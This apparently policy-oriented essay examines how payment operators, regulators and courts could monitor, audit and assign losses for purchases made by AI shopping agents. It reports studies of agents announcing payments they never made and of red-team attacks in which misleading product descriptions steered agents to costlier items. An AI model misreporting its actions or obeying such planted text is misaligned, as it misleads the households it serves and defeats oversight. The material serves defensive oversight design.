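A payment operator might be able to see when a model update changes what agents buy. In one study, when Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the finished version, the model switched from favouring products in the bottom row to favouring those in the top row, and its purchases shifted between products. If different companies sold those products, an operator that could identify payments by Gemini's agents might see money move from one seller to another within days. But if one marketplace collected all the payments, the payee would stay the same and the operator wouldn't see the shift.

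Companies have since replaced most of the models in these two studies, but newer ones still make mistakes that a payment record would not show. Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Commerce World*, gave ten recent models 200 buying and selling tasks each. Their average scores ranged from 66 to 86 per cent. In one task, the agent had to buy a product that cost at most $140 and had at least a year's warranty, giving priority to quality among those that qualified. Claude Sonnet 5 found two suitable products and bought the one that cost $91 and scored 82 for quality, instead of the one that cost $108 and scored 96. The purchase was within budget, the system authorised it and the payment settled.

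Fan and colleagues also measured how much evidence a monitor needs. Of the 2,000 runs, 861 contained at least one error. In 99 of those, or 11.5 per cent, the simulated market ended in the same state as after a fully correct run of the same task, so a monitor who saw only the final state could not have told the two runs apart. If the monitor saw the agent's whole sequence of public actions, 45 runs were still indistinguishable from correct ones.

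That final state included orders and stock, which a bank never sees, so a payment record would probably show fewer of the errors. The 11.5 per cent isn't an estimate for real shopping, though, because many of the tasks involved selling or answering questions, and the researchers chose the tasks to cover a wide range of skills.

Payment records are more useful when an agent misreports what it has done. In *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026), the model Qwen3-30B had a rate of 0.158 for "phantom actions", in which an agent announces something it never did. If an agent says it has paid the grocer but the bank has no record of the payment, the household should believe the bank. Another model, Qwen3.5-35B, was the best at reaching the shopper's goal, but about one in nine items in its final baskets was not on the list. The payment record would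 show a slightly larger payment, which higher prices could also explain.

Signed records have a similar gap. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) reports a red-team test of AP2 that used misleading product descriptions in three kinds of attack on the default models in AP2's sample agents. The attacks succeeded 90, 56 and 73.3 per cent of the time. The third kind steered the agent to a more expensive product and left no trace in the signed record. It succeeded only 1.2 per cent of the time against another company's model, so better training seems to help, but a bank can't tell from a valid signature how well the agent resists manipulation. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, 2026) traces the gap to AP2's design, which protects the details of a purchase only after signing.

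### Central fraud detection

The concentrated systems' monitoring tools mainly target criminals. In India, the Digital Payment Intelligence Corporation shares fraud warnings among banks in real time. Rao (2026), in *RBI Speeds Up IDPIC Rollout To Combat Digital Payment Frauds*, reported in September that the service was being piloted with eight banks and that the RBI wanted to expand it faster. The RBI's innovation arm has also built MuleHunter.AI to find mule accounts, which criminals use to receive stolen money and pass it on.

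If a fake grocer tricks agents at one bank, a shared warning could protect customers of the others within minutes, an advantage over each bank investigating alone. Rao gives no figures for how much fraud the pilot catches or how many honest payments it flags, so it is too early to say how well the system works.

In Brazil, the Pix directory's fraud marks have included the type of fraud since November 2023. Since November 2024, an institution that confirms a customer's involvement in fraud must reject all Pix payments to and from that customer, except refunds. The receiving institution can hold a suspicious payment to an individual for up to 72 hours while it investigates, and since September 2025 it can do the same for payments to businesses. It could therefore stop an agent's payment to a fake shop even after the money has left the customer's account.

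Banco Central do Brasil has also improved its tracing of stolen money. Investigators could previously follow a fraudulent payment only to the first account that received it, so a thief could evade them by quickly moving the money on. According to the bank, an algorithm can now map the likely path through later accounts, including transfers within a single bank, and automatically notify the banks concerned. Each bank blocks the money and decides whether its customer was involved. A Western bank could not map such a path alone, because it sees only the part that passes through its own accounts.

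These tools work only when something is wrong with the recipient, and in most of the shopping experiments the recipient would be an honest business. Fraud marks also do little to protect the first victims of a new fake shop, because someone has to report the shop before it is marked.

Agents may also weaken some existing defences. Some Brazilian banks display a warning before a Pix payment if the payee is new, has many fraud marks or is about to receive an unusually large sum. A person who sees the warning may reconsider, but an agent that pays under a mandate may never encounter it, and one that operates the screen may tap through it. Banks should send such warnings to the customer through a channel the agent doesn't control, or treat them as grounds to refuse the payment.

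Fraud models also have to learn what is normal for agents. Buying groceries at 3 a.m., comparing ten shops in a second and paying three of them might look like fraud, but an agent could do all this legitimately. If banks relax their rules to let such payments through, a hijacked agent will be harder to spot.

### Why most alarms would be false

Harmful payments, like hidden agents, are rare, which makes them hard to detect without many false alarms. Suppose UPI handles 800 million payments a day, agents make 1 per cent of them, and one in 100,000 of the agents' payments is harmful. That gives 8 million agent payments a day, 80 of them harmful. A detector that caught 90 per cent of the harmful payments and wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of the other agent payments would catch 72 harmful payments a day and wrongly flag about 8,000 harmless ones. These rates are illustrative.

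The share of alarms that are correct is:

*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Here *p* is the share of payments that are harmful, *t* is the share of harmful payments the detector catches, and *f* is the share of good payments it wrongly flags. The right-hand column below shows the same detector applied to a much more common problem.

| | Harm in 1 of 100,000 payments | Mistakes in 1 of 100 payments |
|---|---|---|
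| **Agent payments a day** | 8,000,000 | 8,000,000 |
| **Bad payments** | 80 | 80,000 |
| **Bad payments caught** | 72 | 72,000 |
| **False alarms** | About 8,000 | About 7,900 |
| **Share of alarms that are correct** | 0.9% | 90% |

When harm is rare, more than 99 per cent of the alarms are false. For half of the alarms to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag at most nine in every million harmless payments. If investigators spent ten minutes on each alarm, about 170 people would have to work full-time to find 72 harmful payments a day.

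The monitoring could still be worthwhile if the response is simple, such as asking the customer to confirm the payment, because this would interrupt only one agent payment in a thousand.

The experiments suggest that ordinary shopping mistakes are much more common than one in 100,000, which supports the far more encouraging figures in the right-hand column. But no operator could build the detector those figures describe from payment records alone, because the mistakes barely show up in them.

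Combining records would help with both fraud and mistakes. Suppose a second check compares each flagged payment with the customer's request and the basket. If it keeps 90 per cent of the true alarms and only 1 per cent of the false ones, it leaves about 65 true alarms and 80 false ones a day, so nearly half the alarms would be correct. Tencent could run both checks itself if it keeps the necessary records. NPCI or a Western bank would first have to get the request from the AI company.

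### Many agents making the same mistake

A central operator is most likely to catch an ordinary error when thousands of agents make it. Suppose a popular shopping agent makes 200,000 UPI payments a day. Customers' banks normally see a second, identical payment to the same shop within an hour in 1 per cent of cases. A faulty update then makes the agent place some orders twice, and the rate rises to 1.5 per cent.

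NPCI would expect about 2,000 repeats a day and see 3,000. If the repeats are independent, the daily count would normally vary by about 45, so the increase would be unmistakable. A bank that handles 1,000 of these payments would expect 10 repeats and see 15. Its count would normally vary by about 3, so it could easily attribute the increase to chance. Two hundred such banks could each hold part of the evidence without any of them noticing the fault.

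Real shopping varies more than this because of weekends, holidays and sales, but the central operator would still have a large advantage over a single bank. Its advantage over a card network is much smaller. If Visa carried a third of the agent's payments, it would see 1,000 repeats where it expected about 670, with a normal variation of about 26. It would find the fault almost as easily as NPCI. The Western mix is weakest where payments are spread over many banks and processors and no large network carries enough of them.

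The calculation also assumes that the operator can tell which payments came from this agent. Without an agent marker in the payment message, an extra 1,000 repeats would go unnoticed among some 800 million ordinary payments. A marker that also identified the model and its version would help more, because several companies' agents might share the same faulty model. On Pix, the central bank's count would also exclude payments within a single institution.

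The AI company can often find such a fault first, because it knows when it changed the model and can monitor its agent's purchases across UPI, cards and wallets. But it may have reason not to disclose the fault. NPCI's records would let the RBI independently check what the company reports and compare its agent with competitors' agents.

### Checks before the payment

The experiments suggest that it would be better to catch a poor choice before the agent pays. Louck and colleagues designed a defence for AP2 that checks the basket against the products the agent was offered and the spending the customer approved. In their tests, it blocked two of the three kinds of attack without blocking any legitimate purchases. It couldn't reliably detect the third, in which the agent chose a genuine but more expensive product, so it asked the customer to confirm any spending the original instruction hadn't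 covered. Setting a clear budget at the start would avoid many of these requests.

*Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) describes a different check, which uses a second, cheaper model. This model receives only the shopper's stated concern and the product information. If that information isn't sufficient, the software blocks the purchase until the shopper confirms it. Suppose someone in the household has a nut allergy and the label on the oil doesn't mention nuts. The shopping agent may be biased towards buying the oil because it was instructed to complete the purchase. The second model never receives those instructions, so they can't bias it towards approval.

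Both checks need the request and the product information, which usually means that the company running the agent would be marking its own work.

A regulator could get more independent evidence by examining a random sample of purchases. For example, it could require an AI company or Tencent to hand over records of 1,000 purchases a month, including the customer's request, the options the agent found, the basket and the payment, with names and addresses removed. If 5 per cent of purchases were wrong, a sample of that size would usually give an estimate within about 1.4 percentage points of the true rate. The regulator could then compare each new model with the last one. The company must not choose the sample, so the payment operator could draw it from its own records.

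Sampling will usually miss very rare harms. If only one purchase in 100,000 is harmful, a sample of 1,000 has a 99 per cent chance of containing none. An overseer therefore needs samples to measure common mistakes and automatic alarms to look for fraud. India and Brazil already have a good base for such alarms. To measure common mistakes, an overseer of UPI or Pix would still need access to AI companies' records, much as in the West, while an overseer of WeChat could get most of the evidence from Tencent.

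### Actions that move no money

An agent can do harm without paying anyone. It might cancel an insurance policy, send a customer's address to a dishonest seller, accept unfavourable terms or book a table that nobody intends to use. UPI and Pix have no record of these actions, so monitoring payments more closely would not reveal them.

Some harm happens before the payment, and the payment itself looks normal. In one run of the market built by Fan and colleagues, a seller's agent repeated the buyer's exact private budget in a message, but a privacy filter stopped it. If a real shopping agent told a seller that a household would pay up to ₹800 for groceries, the seller might raise the price from ₹640 to ₹790. The bank would see a payment within the household's limit. Other harm shows up late in payment records. If an agent signs up for a free trial, the first charge may come a month later, when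 the customer has forgotten about it.

TechNode's *WeChat is testing an “AI social” feature that lets two assistants talk* (2026) describes a limited trial in which a user's assistant, Xiaowei, contacts a friend's Xiaowei to arrange a meal or coordinate their schedules. The users step in for authorisation and important decisions. An assistant could disclose a private appointment or agree to the wrong day without making a payment.

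Tencent could monitor those conversations because they take place on its own service, but it would have to examine private messages between friends. If the user's agent sent the invitation by e-mail instead, Tencent would not see it. The company that runs the agent could keep a record in both cases, so an overseer who wants to monitor more than purchases needs access to that company's logs, even in a country where one operator handles nearly every payment.

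## Auditing a disputed payment and assigning the loss

Suppose a household tells its agent to restock the usual items and spend less than ₹2,000 a week. Instead of rice, lentils and ordinary cooking oil for ₹640, the agent buys imported olive oil for ₹1,800. Monitoring misses the mistake, and the household discovers it when the groceries arrive. The grocer delivered what the agent ordered, but the account holder says nobody told the agent to buy olive oil and wants the money back.

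The disputed payment for the oil has at least four possible explanations. Someone in the household may have asked for the oil and forgotten, the agent may have misread "the usual", text on a product page may have steered the agent, or a stranger may have taken control of it. The payment looks the same in all four cases, so an investigator needs other evidence to decide who should bear the loss.

### The records that would settle it

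| Record | What it could settle | Who holds it | How long they keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Instruction** | Whether anyone asked for olive oil | AI company; Tencent, for requests to its assistant | Depends mostly on the company's policy |
| **Authorisation** | Whether the agent could spend ₹1,800 at a grocer | Payment app and banks; Tencent on WeChat; wallet and shop under AP2 | Usually as long as the payment record |
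| **Agent's steps** | Whether it misread the request or followed planted text | AI company; Tencent, for its assistant | Depends mostly on the company's policy |
| **Order** | What the agent asked the grocer to send | Grocer, any marketplace | At least three years on Chinese e-commerce platforms; elsewhere often years, for tax |
| **Payment** | Who received the money, and when | Banks, payment operator | At least five years in India, the US and the EU; ten in Brazil and China |

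Anti-money-laundering laws set the minimum time for keeping payment records. They generally don't apply to a company that only supplies the agent, so the records that matter most in this dispute, those of the instruction and the agent's steps, may be deleted first. Brazilians have 80 days to dispute a Pix payment as fraud. If an AI company deleted its logs after 30 days, a customer who complained in the third month might find only records of the order and the payment.

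To fill that gap, an investigator needs a log made at the time of the purchase, with the version of the model and the product pages as the agent received them. The agent's own explanation isn't reliable evidence. If the household asks why it bought olive oil, the model will write a plausible answer that may not match what happened. Repeating the request doesn't settle the question either, because the model may choose differently and the shop may have changed its pages.

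The account holder can usually get the payment record from the bank and the order from the grocer. In the EU, Brazil and China, people also have a legal right to a copy of their personal data. That copy should include what they typed to the agent but may not include every step the agent took. In the United States this right depends on the state, and India is still phasing one in. A court can order companies within its reach to produce their records. A payments regulator can demand records from banks and operators, but often can't demand them from the AI company.

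### Pix returns money after fraud, not after a mistake

Brazil's Special Return Mechanism, known as MED, lets the recipient's bank take money back out of its customer's account without asking permission each time. Banco Central do Brasil's *Guia de implementação dos procedimentos de devolução no Pix* sets out the procedure for fraud:

1. The customer disputes the payment through the bank's app or customer service, within 80 days.
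2. The customer's bank opens a recovery request in the Pix directory, ideally within ten minutes and without first asking for proof.
3. The directory traces the money and notifies the banks that received it. They immediately block what is left, up to the amount requested.
4. Each of those banks has seven days to decide whether its customer committed fraud.
5. If the banks confirm fraud, the victim's bank has 72 hours to start the refund.
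6. The directory asks the receiving banks for the money one after another, and each has six hours to return it.

If four banks have to return money, the process can take about eleven days.

In 2025, before tracing went beyond the first account, banks using Pix's refund mechanism (MED) recovered an average of 9.3 per cent of the disputed value, according to Banco Central do Brasil's October presentation *Aprimoramentos no Mecanismo Especial de Devolução* (2025). The new version, MED 2.0, became compulsory in February 2026. According to Jornal de Brasília's *BC esclarece informação sobre Mecanismo Especial de Devolução 2 0* (2026), the central bank said that tracing through several layers of accounts had been in operation since 11 May.

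In the presentation's worked example, a fraudster steals 1,000 and empties the first account, so the old version would recover nothing. MED 2.0 recovers 200, 50 and 750 from accounts the money later moved to. The example shows how the tracing works but does not indicate the actual recovery rate. According to Banco Central do Brasil's *28ª Reunião Plenária* (2026), the bank was still developing measures of MED 2.0's effectiveness in March 2026.

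MED wouldn't refund the olive oil even if the grocer had plenty of money. It covers fraud, even when the victim approved the payment with a password or fingerprint, and sellers who send nothing or something completely different from what the customer bought. It excludes payments that the customer regrets and commercial disputes, which the central bank directs to the courts. If the agent had placed the order twice, the household would probably have no claim to the second payment either, because the guide excludes a payer who makes two orders but wanted only one. A bank can ask for a payment back if its own system duplicated it.

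An honest grocer could still lose access to the money for a while. The dispute form in Brazilian banking apps lists types of fraud, but not a mistake by an agent. If the account holder chose "other", their bank would have to open a recovery request, and the grocer's bank would block the money while it investigated. Some customers may also lie. The central bank has given recipients 80 days instead of 30 to contest a fraudulent refund, to protect merchants from a scam that made them lose money twice, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *Como é a nova regra do Pix* (2026).

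Pix Automático, the service for recurring charges, has a rule that would suit agents better. If a bank sends a payment that doesn't match the customer's authorisation, it must refund the customer from its own funds within 24 hours of the request. It can then try to recover the money from the recipient. If Brazil applied this rule to agents, a bank that let an agent exceed its limit would have to refund the customer, but the household would still get nothing for the olive oil because it was within the limit.

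MED also excludes payment initiators, the companies most likely to connect agents to Pix. Banco Central do Brasil has put off including them until 2027 or later, although an initiator may hold the record that links an agent's request to the payment.

Consumer law may help this household more than payment rules. Brazil gives online buyers seven days to change their minds and cancel. The EU gives them 14 and China seven, with exceptions such as perishable food. An unopened bottle of olive oil would normally qualify, and the household wouldn't have to prove anything about its agent. The right to cancel is less useful for a hotel room on a fixed date or a service already performed. India and the United States have no such general national right for online purchases, so buyers there depend more on the shop's policy.

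### Complaints on UPI, mediation on WeChat, chargebacks on cards

A UPI customer complains first to the payment app, then to the app's partner bank, then to the customer's own bank and finally to NPCI. If a bank hasn't resolved a complaint within 30 days, the customer can go to the RBI's ombudsman. This process works well when the parties' records differ, for example because the customer's bank debited the account but the grocer's bank never credited the grocer. In the olive oil dispute, all the payment records would match. NPCI could confirm that the household set up a mandate, the agent used it and the grocer received ₹1,800, but it couldn't confirm what the household had asked the agent to buy.

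On WeChat, the household would complain to the business behind the mini-program and could then ask Tencent to mediate. Tencent has influence over the business, which depends on WeChat for customers. If Tencent has kept the request, the order and the payment, it could quickly find out whether anyone had mentioned olive oil. But if its own assistant made the mistake, Tencent would be judging a claim against itself, using evidence it controls.

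A card customer can ask the issuing bank for a chargeback. The bank sends the claim through the card network to the shop's bank, which takes the money back from the shop. The shop can respond with evidence such as the order and proof of delivery, and the network can decide the case if the banks don't agree. The usual grounds include fraud, goods that never arrived and goods that don't match their description, but not an agent's poor judgement.

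A better record could therefore help the grocer defeat the household's claim. A signed AP2 mandate that allowed "groceries under ₹2,000" would show that the purchase met the household's conditions. If the mandate instead listed rice, lentils and sunflower oil, the grocer should have rejected the order, and the household would have a strong case. How precisely the household wrote its conditions may matter more than which payment system it used.

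### Strong evidence, empty account

A fake shop is a different matter, because even conclusive evidence can't recover money that has gone. The share of disputed money that customers get back is roughly:

*a* × *m*

Here *a* is the share of the disputed money for which the banks accept the claim, and *m* is the share of that money they can still collect. If better records raise *a* from 50 to 100 per cent, recovery rises from 5 to 10 per cent of the disputed money when *m* is 10 per cent, and from 50 to 100 per cent when *m* is 100 per cent.

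Instant, final settlement lowers *m*, because a thief can empty an account before the victim notices. If the recipient's account is empty, Banco Central do Brasil doesn't require either bank to cover the loss, provided both followed the rules. A bank that wrongly rejects a fraud claim is liable, however. In a card chargeback, the merchant's bank generally has to pay even if the merchant has disappeared, so it has a reason to check merchants before accepting them. Merchants help pay for this protection through card fees.

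MED 2.0 is meant to raise *m* by following the money from account to account. But it can recover only money that is still in an account, so cards protect the victim of a fake shop better than Pix does.

### Was the purchase "unauthorised"?

Under laws that protect bank customers, the first question is usually whether the customer authorised the payment. This test works for a stolen card, because the thief had no permission to use it, but the household's agent had permission and used it badly.

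In the United States, Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumers' accounts and defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone else starts without actual authority and that brings the consumer no benefit. The household gave the agent authority and received a bottle of olive oil, so it would struggle to show either. A customer who gives another person the means to use an account is also generally responsible for that person's transfers until the customer tells the bank to stop them. Courts would have to decide how far this rule applies to software. Separate rules for credit cards cap the customer's liability for unauthorised use at $50, but the household would face a similar question about authority.

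In the EU, a bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. Its record that someone used the right credentials isn't always enough to prove that the customer consented. This helps a customer if a stranger hijacks their agent. But if the agent acted within a valid mandate, the bank can argue that the customer had already consented.

Another EU rule fits the household's complaint better. When a merchant collects a payment under an authorisation that didn't state the exact amount, the customer has eight weeks to ask for a refund if the amount was more than they could reasonably have expected. A household that normally spends ₹640 might argue that ₹1,800 was unexpected, but its own ₹2,000 limit would weaken that argument. The rule covers only the amount, so it wouldn't help if the agent bought the wrong oil at the usual price.

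India's central bank issued rules in 2017 that divided losses by fault. A customer paid nothing if a third party caused the loss and the customer reported it within three working days. Customers who had negligently shared their payment credentials bore the loss until they reported it. These rules fit a stolen password much better than an agent that misunderstood a request. A customer who gave an agent a UPI PIN might also lose protection against theft. NPCI's pending liability framework for agents would need to cover both cases.

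China's E-Commerce Law makes the payment provider bear the loss from an unauthorised payment unless it can prove that the customer was at fault. The August convention on agent payments likewise makes the provider responsible for the safety of its service. Chinese customers therefore know where to complain, but the provider can still argue that an unwanted purchase within the limit was authorised. Brazilian courts hold banks strictly liable for third-party fraud in banking operations, so a bank may have to pay even when MED recovers nothing. This rule doesn't cover an agent that buys the wrong oil, because that isn't fraud.

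Clifford Chance's notes on the June roundtable include an example that is easier to decide. If a customer sets a maximum of £200 and the agent buys a product for £202, the agent has plainly exceeded its authority, even though the customer might be happy with the purchase. The household in the olive oil dispute has lost far more, but its agent stayed within the limit. A legal test based only on the spending limit would therefore protect the customer who was charged £2 too much but not the household that received the wrong groceries.

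*Cashfree's AI bill payments* (Makhana Mornings, 2026) points out that a spending limit doesn't check whether a bill is correct. On 24 November 2026 the Indian payment company Cashfree introduced an invite-only prepaid wallet that lets an AI assistant pay electricity, broadband, gas and phone bills. The user sets an amount, a number of payments and an expiry date for each task. If the electricity company charges twice what the user owes and the total is still under the limit, the assistant has permission to pay it.

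### Who should pay

Some of the roundtable's participants thought existing law was adequate because courts already deal with human agents and automated trading. Others saw a gap because no legally recognised framework covers delegating payment authority to an AI agent. The participants also expected lawsuits over agents that run up large costs while pursuing a goal the user set.

| Who would pay | Argument for | Argument against |
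|---|---|---|
| **Customer** | Chose the agent and its limits, and would have a reason to set them carefully | Can't inspect the model or predict how it will read a request |
| **Payment provider** | Has money, a complaints service and a regulator | May never have seen the request or the basket |
| **AI company** | Controls the model and holds the log | May be outside payments regulation; for a model people run themselves, there may be no such company to pay |
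| **Shop** | Controls its product pages and can turn agents away | Can't know what the household wanted |
| **Insurer** | Can compensate the customer before anyone proves fault | Adds a cost to every purchase and can make suppliers less careful |

The case for making the payment provider pay is mostly practical, because a customer can complain to one company, which can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. But Clifford Chance's notes record a concern that if regulators can reach only financial institutions, those institutions will carry the burden while technology companies remain unregulated. A bank that has to pay for mistakes it can't detect may refuse to deal with agents.

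Liability seems easier to justify when it falls on the party that had control. A bank that lets a payment exceed a limit it was supposed to enforce should refund it, as with Pix Automático. If the agent stayed within the bank's limit but disobeyed its user, the AI company should pay. A shop that planted misleading instructions should reimburse whoever compensated the customer. A merchant should be liable for a shopping agent it supplies, which the roundtable's participants thought was fairly straightforward. A customer who merely regrets a purchase the agent made correctly should rely on the right to return it.

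This division works only if someone can prove what the user asked for. A regulator could require the AI company to keep the instruction and a record of the agent's steps until the deadline for disputes has passed, and presume that the customer is right if the company can't produce them. The company would then have a reason to keep good logs, and could use them to defeat false claims. But it would also store more private conversations for longer. Keeping only the parts that led to a purchase would reduce the loss of privacy, though a request for groceries can still reveal an illness or a religion.

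Insurance could cover cases where the evidence remains unclear. If one purchase in 100 went wrong and the average purchase was ₹640, full refunds would cost ₹6.40 per purchase, before administrative costs and any money recovered from returned goods. That might be affordable for groceries. Roundtable participants discussed insurance for higher-value transactions. They also raised the idea of a duty on agents to act in the consumer's best interests. This would help if a platform's agent had chosen the olive oil because the platform earned more from it, even though the purchase met every condition the household had set.

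### What a court, a regulator or a researcher can find out

A court could gather evidence most easily on WeChat. If the household used Tencent's assistant, one court order to Tencent could produce most of it, perhaps with a second to the shop for the full list of items. For UPI, Pix or cards, the court would normally need to get records from the AI company, the grocer and at least one bank, and match them. This would be much easier if all three recorded the same order number.

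But records from several companies are harder to falsify. If Tencent deleted or altered the request, the shop and the household's bank might have nothing to expose the change. Under AP2, the grocer, the wallet and the payment processor can each hold signed documents about the same basket, so a court could compare them. Those documents still wouldn't show why the agent chose olive oil. Evidence is therefore quicker to find on WeChat, but signed records held by several companies are better when one of them may be lying.

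Brazil's central bank operates Pix's settlement system and directory, so it already has much of the payment evidence. The RBI can inspect NPCI and the banks, and China's central bank supervises Tencent's payment business. None of these powers automatically extends to an independent AI company's logs.

Researchers get much less. Pix is the most open of the three concentrated systems. Banco Central do Brasil's *Relatório de Gestão do Pix 2023-2025* describes its public statistics, open-data page and daily settlement figures. The central bank is also subject to Brazil's access-to-information law, and its *Relatório da Ouvidoria 2025* names an official who coordinates the monitoring of that law. But bank secrecy protects individual payments, and researchers can't use totals without a marker for agents to measure how often agents buy the wrong thing. NPCI also publishes totals. Tencent and the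 card networks are private companies, and outside researchers normally have no right to see their transaction records.

A routine audit can confirm that a payment operator protects its data and settles the correct amounts without the auditor seeing any customer's request to an agent. An independent audit of agents would need records of the request, the agent's steps, the basket and the payment for the same purchase.

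An overseer could test whether such an audit is possible by picking 50 disputed purchases from the payment operator's data and asking every company involved for its records of them. The overseer would measure how many purchases an outsider could fully reconstruct, how long this took, and how often the companies' records disagreed. Some of the purchases should be almost 80 days old, to show whether the agent's log is kept for as long as the customer can complain.

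## Keeping the central system from failing

Spending limits, fraud alarms and payment records are useful only while the payment system works. It can fail because too many messages overload it or because thieves break in. UPI's best-known recent failures came from overload, while attackers have stolen large sums through firms that connect institutions to Pix. Agents could add to both risks, because software can retry a failed task endlessly and the companies that run agents may hold payment permissions for millions of people.

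### How status checks slowed UPI down

UPI had major outages on 26 March, 2 April and 12 April 2025, according to Upstox's *Banks told to audit UPI systems, follow new API usage norms* (2025), though some reports list a fourth. On 26 March UPI handled 550 million payments, about 7 per cent below that month's daily average of 591 million. An unnamed person told Business Standard that the 2 April outage involved problems at the State Bank of India (SBI), the country's biggest bank.

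The longest outage came on 12 April. Only about half of UPI payments succeeded for two hours, and about 80 per cent did for the next three, according to NPCI's explanation to banks, reported in India TV's *UPI outage caused due to certain banks* (2025). If people tried to pay at the average rate for March, roughly 39 million attempts failed.

NPCI traced the problem to a request called "Check Transaction", which a bank sends to find out whether a payment has gone through. The requests piled up in a loop:

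1. One bank is slow to answer. A typical UPI payment takes ten "hops" between apps, banks and NPCI, as Business Standard's *UPI outages* (2025) explains, and a delay at any of them holds up the payment.
2. Other banks receive no confirmation, so they ask NPCI for the payment's status.
3. NPCI's switch has to handle these requests as well as new payments, and it slows down.
4. More payments go unconfirmed, and the banks send even more requests.

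BOOM's *UPI Faced a Crash This Weekend* reports that some banks also kept asking about old payments, and that NPCI told the main bank responsible to stop sending the requests for a while. *NPCI Issues 2 Circulars on API Usage* (Kawale and Panda, 2025) quotes a senior banker who said the banks had enough capacity, but nothing limited how often they could ask.

NPCI's *Guideline on usage of UPI API's* (2020) had already restricted these requests to processing a customer's transaction, managing risk and other purposes NPCI had approved. But a participant in UPI told Business Standard that nobody enforced the existing limits, because the system "works with trusted partners". NPCI blamed the banks, but its own switch accepted the excess requests.

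NPCI reported that UPI was up 99.72 per cent of the time that April. It would get that figure by counting the two worst hours as downtime and ignoring the three hours when one payment in five failed. Counting all five hours would give 99.31 per cent. NPCI's downtime list has no entry for 2 April, presumably because the fault was at a bank. An overseer should therefore ask for each bank's hourly share of successful payments, as well as the operator's uptime.

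### What a million agents would add

On 26 April, two weeks after the longest outage, NPCI issued a circular telling banks to wait 90 seconds before checking a payment's status and to check at most three times in two hours. Free Press Journal's *UPI Status Check Rules Tightened, NPCI Moves To Prevent Repeat Outages* adds that some banks could start checking after 45 to 60 seconds. Banks also had to commission an immediate audit of their systems and review their use of status checks every year.

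Further caps took effect on 1 August 2025. A customer can check a balance at most 50 times a day in each app. Payment apps and their banks also had to confirm in writing that they limit their requests. According to Outlook Money's *NPCI Tightens UPI API Rules From August 1 After Repeated Outages*, NPCI can penalise those that don't comply, stop them from adding customers or restrict their access to UPI.

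NPCI reported 100 per cent uptime from May to August 2025. But it had also reported 100 per cent uptime for each of the 37 months before March 2025, so those four months are weak evidence that the new rules work.

Agents could recreate the loop on a larger scale. Suppose one million agents each have a failed payment and check it every ten seconds:

1,000,000 ÷ 10 = 100,000 requests a second

UPI averaged about 9,500 payments a second in November 2026, according to Business Today's *UPI in November* (2026), so the agents would make more than ten status checks for every payment. This ratio somewhat overstates the extra load, because each payment already involves several messages. At ten hops per payment, UPI's participants normally exchange about 95,000 messages a second, so the agents would roughly double the traffic if their payment apps passed on every check.

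How the agents space their checks makes an enormous difference:

| When one million agents check a failed payment | Requests a second |
|---|---|
| **Every ten seconds** | 100,000 |
| **Once, exactly 90 seconds later, if all the payments failed within the same minute** | About 16,700 |
| **Once, at a random moment in the next half hour** | About 560 |
| **Three times, spread evenly over two hours** | About 420 |

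A waiting period alone can produce a new surge when it ends. Engineers avoid this by adding a random delay and making each wait longer than the last.

An agent might also retry the payment itself. If half of all attempts fail, an agent that keeps trying until one succeeds makes two attempts per purchase on average (1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2). The household could pay for its groceries twice if the first payment went through but the confirmation got lost. The agent's payment app should reuse the original transaction's ID when it retries, so the bank can recognise the duplicate.

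NPCI's caps apply to banks and payment apps, and an agent normally reaches UPI through one of them. The app can answer the agent's repeated requests from its own records instead of querying NPCI each time. The caps would be harder to enforce under the planned Unified Agent Protocol if thousands of merchants connected directly to NPCI.

The rules also don't specify whether an agent's request counts as the customer's. BOOM's *NPCI Rolls Out New Limits On UPI Balance Checks, Among Other Guidelines* reports that banks must restrict requests that no customer has started during peak hours, from 10 am to 1 pm and from 5 pm to 9:30 pm. If an agent orders rice by itself at 6 pm under a mandate, a bank could reasonably classify the request as started by the customer or not. NPCI has already moved automatic payments for subscriptions and investments out of peak hours. It could do the same with an agent's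 payments for routine groceries, but not with its payment for a train ticket that may sell out.

Pix has a better arrangement for payments that can wait. Banco Central do Brasil's *Relatório Anual do SPI* describes a separate channel for scheduled and other non-urgent payments, which carried only 0.41 per cent of the settlement system's payments in December 2025. If agents' routine orders used that channel, a surge of them would be less likely to delay someone paying in a shop. The settlement system was available 99.98 per cent of the time over the last three months of 2025, which amounts to about 26 minutes of downtime.

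### Breaking in through a supplier

On 30 June 2025, thieves attacked Pix through C&M Software, a company that connects smaller financial institutions to the central bank's network. The Daily Hodl's *$100,000,000 Stolen From Central Bank of Brazil in Single Night* (2025), drawing on an Associated Press story, reports that they used security credentials that, according to police, an insider had sold them. The headline is misleading because the money belonged to institutions that keep accounts at the central bank to settle payments.

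Estimates of the loss vary widely. São Paulo's police put the total above R$800 million (about $148 million), according to TecnetOne's *The biggest cyberattack on Brazil's financial system*. That included R$541 million from BMP, which provides banking technology to other companies. The $100 million in the headline is close to BMP's loss alone. *The Perfect Storm*, published by LACNIC, the region's internet registry, gives preliminary estimates of $80 million to $800 million, but the upper end is hard to reconcile with the police figure.

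BMP said that none of its customers lost money. The thieves had robbed at least six institutions. The central bank suspended C&M to contain the theft, and the suspension disrupted Pix at almost 300 institutions, according to Apura Cyber Intelligence's *Multi million dollar attack on the Brazilian financial system* (2025). It may well have prevented further losses, but it affected up to about fifty times as many institutions as the theft.

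Two months later, on 29 August, attackers broke into Sinqia, another company that processes Pix payments for banks, and tried to move more than $130 million. Sinqia halted its Pix processing when it noticed the breach, according to ThaiCERT's *Hackers Breach Fintech Firm to Attempt $130 Million Theft via Pix* (2025).

Both attacks entered through a supplier at the edge of the system. A customer's spending limit or fingerprint does not protect against this kind of theft, because the thief can send orders that appear to come from the bank itself.

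An AI company could become a similar weak point, because a low limit for each customer does not cap the total exposure at one supplier. If the company could trigger payments for one million customers who had each set aside ₹10,000 in Reserve Pay, an attacker who took over its systems would have access to ₹10 billion (about $105 million), slightly more than BMP lost. Reserve Pay restricts payments to specific merchants, which would make the money harder to steal, but the attacker could still cause a huge number of unwanted orders.

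AI may also help thieves break into financial systems. Grandi (2026), in *PF desarticula esquema de invasões a bancos*, reports that on 1 December 2026 Brazil's Federal Police acted against a group that had allegedly used an AI tool to do this and may have taken R$3 million. That is less than 1 per cent of BMP's loss.

### New rules for every supplier

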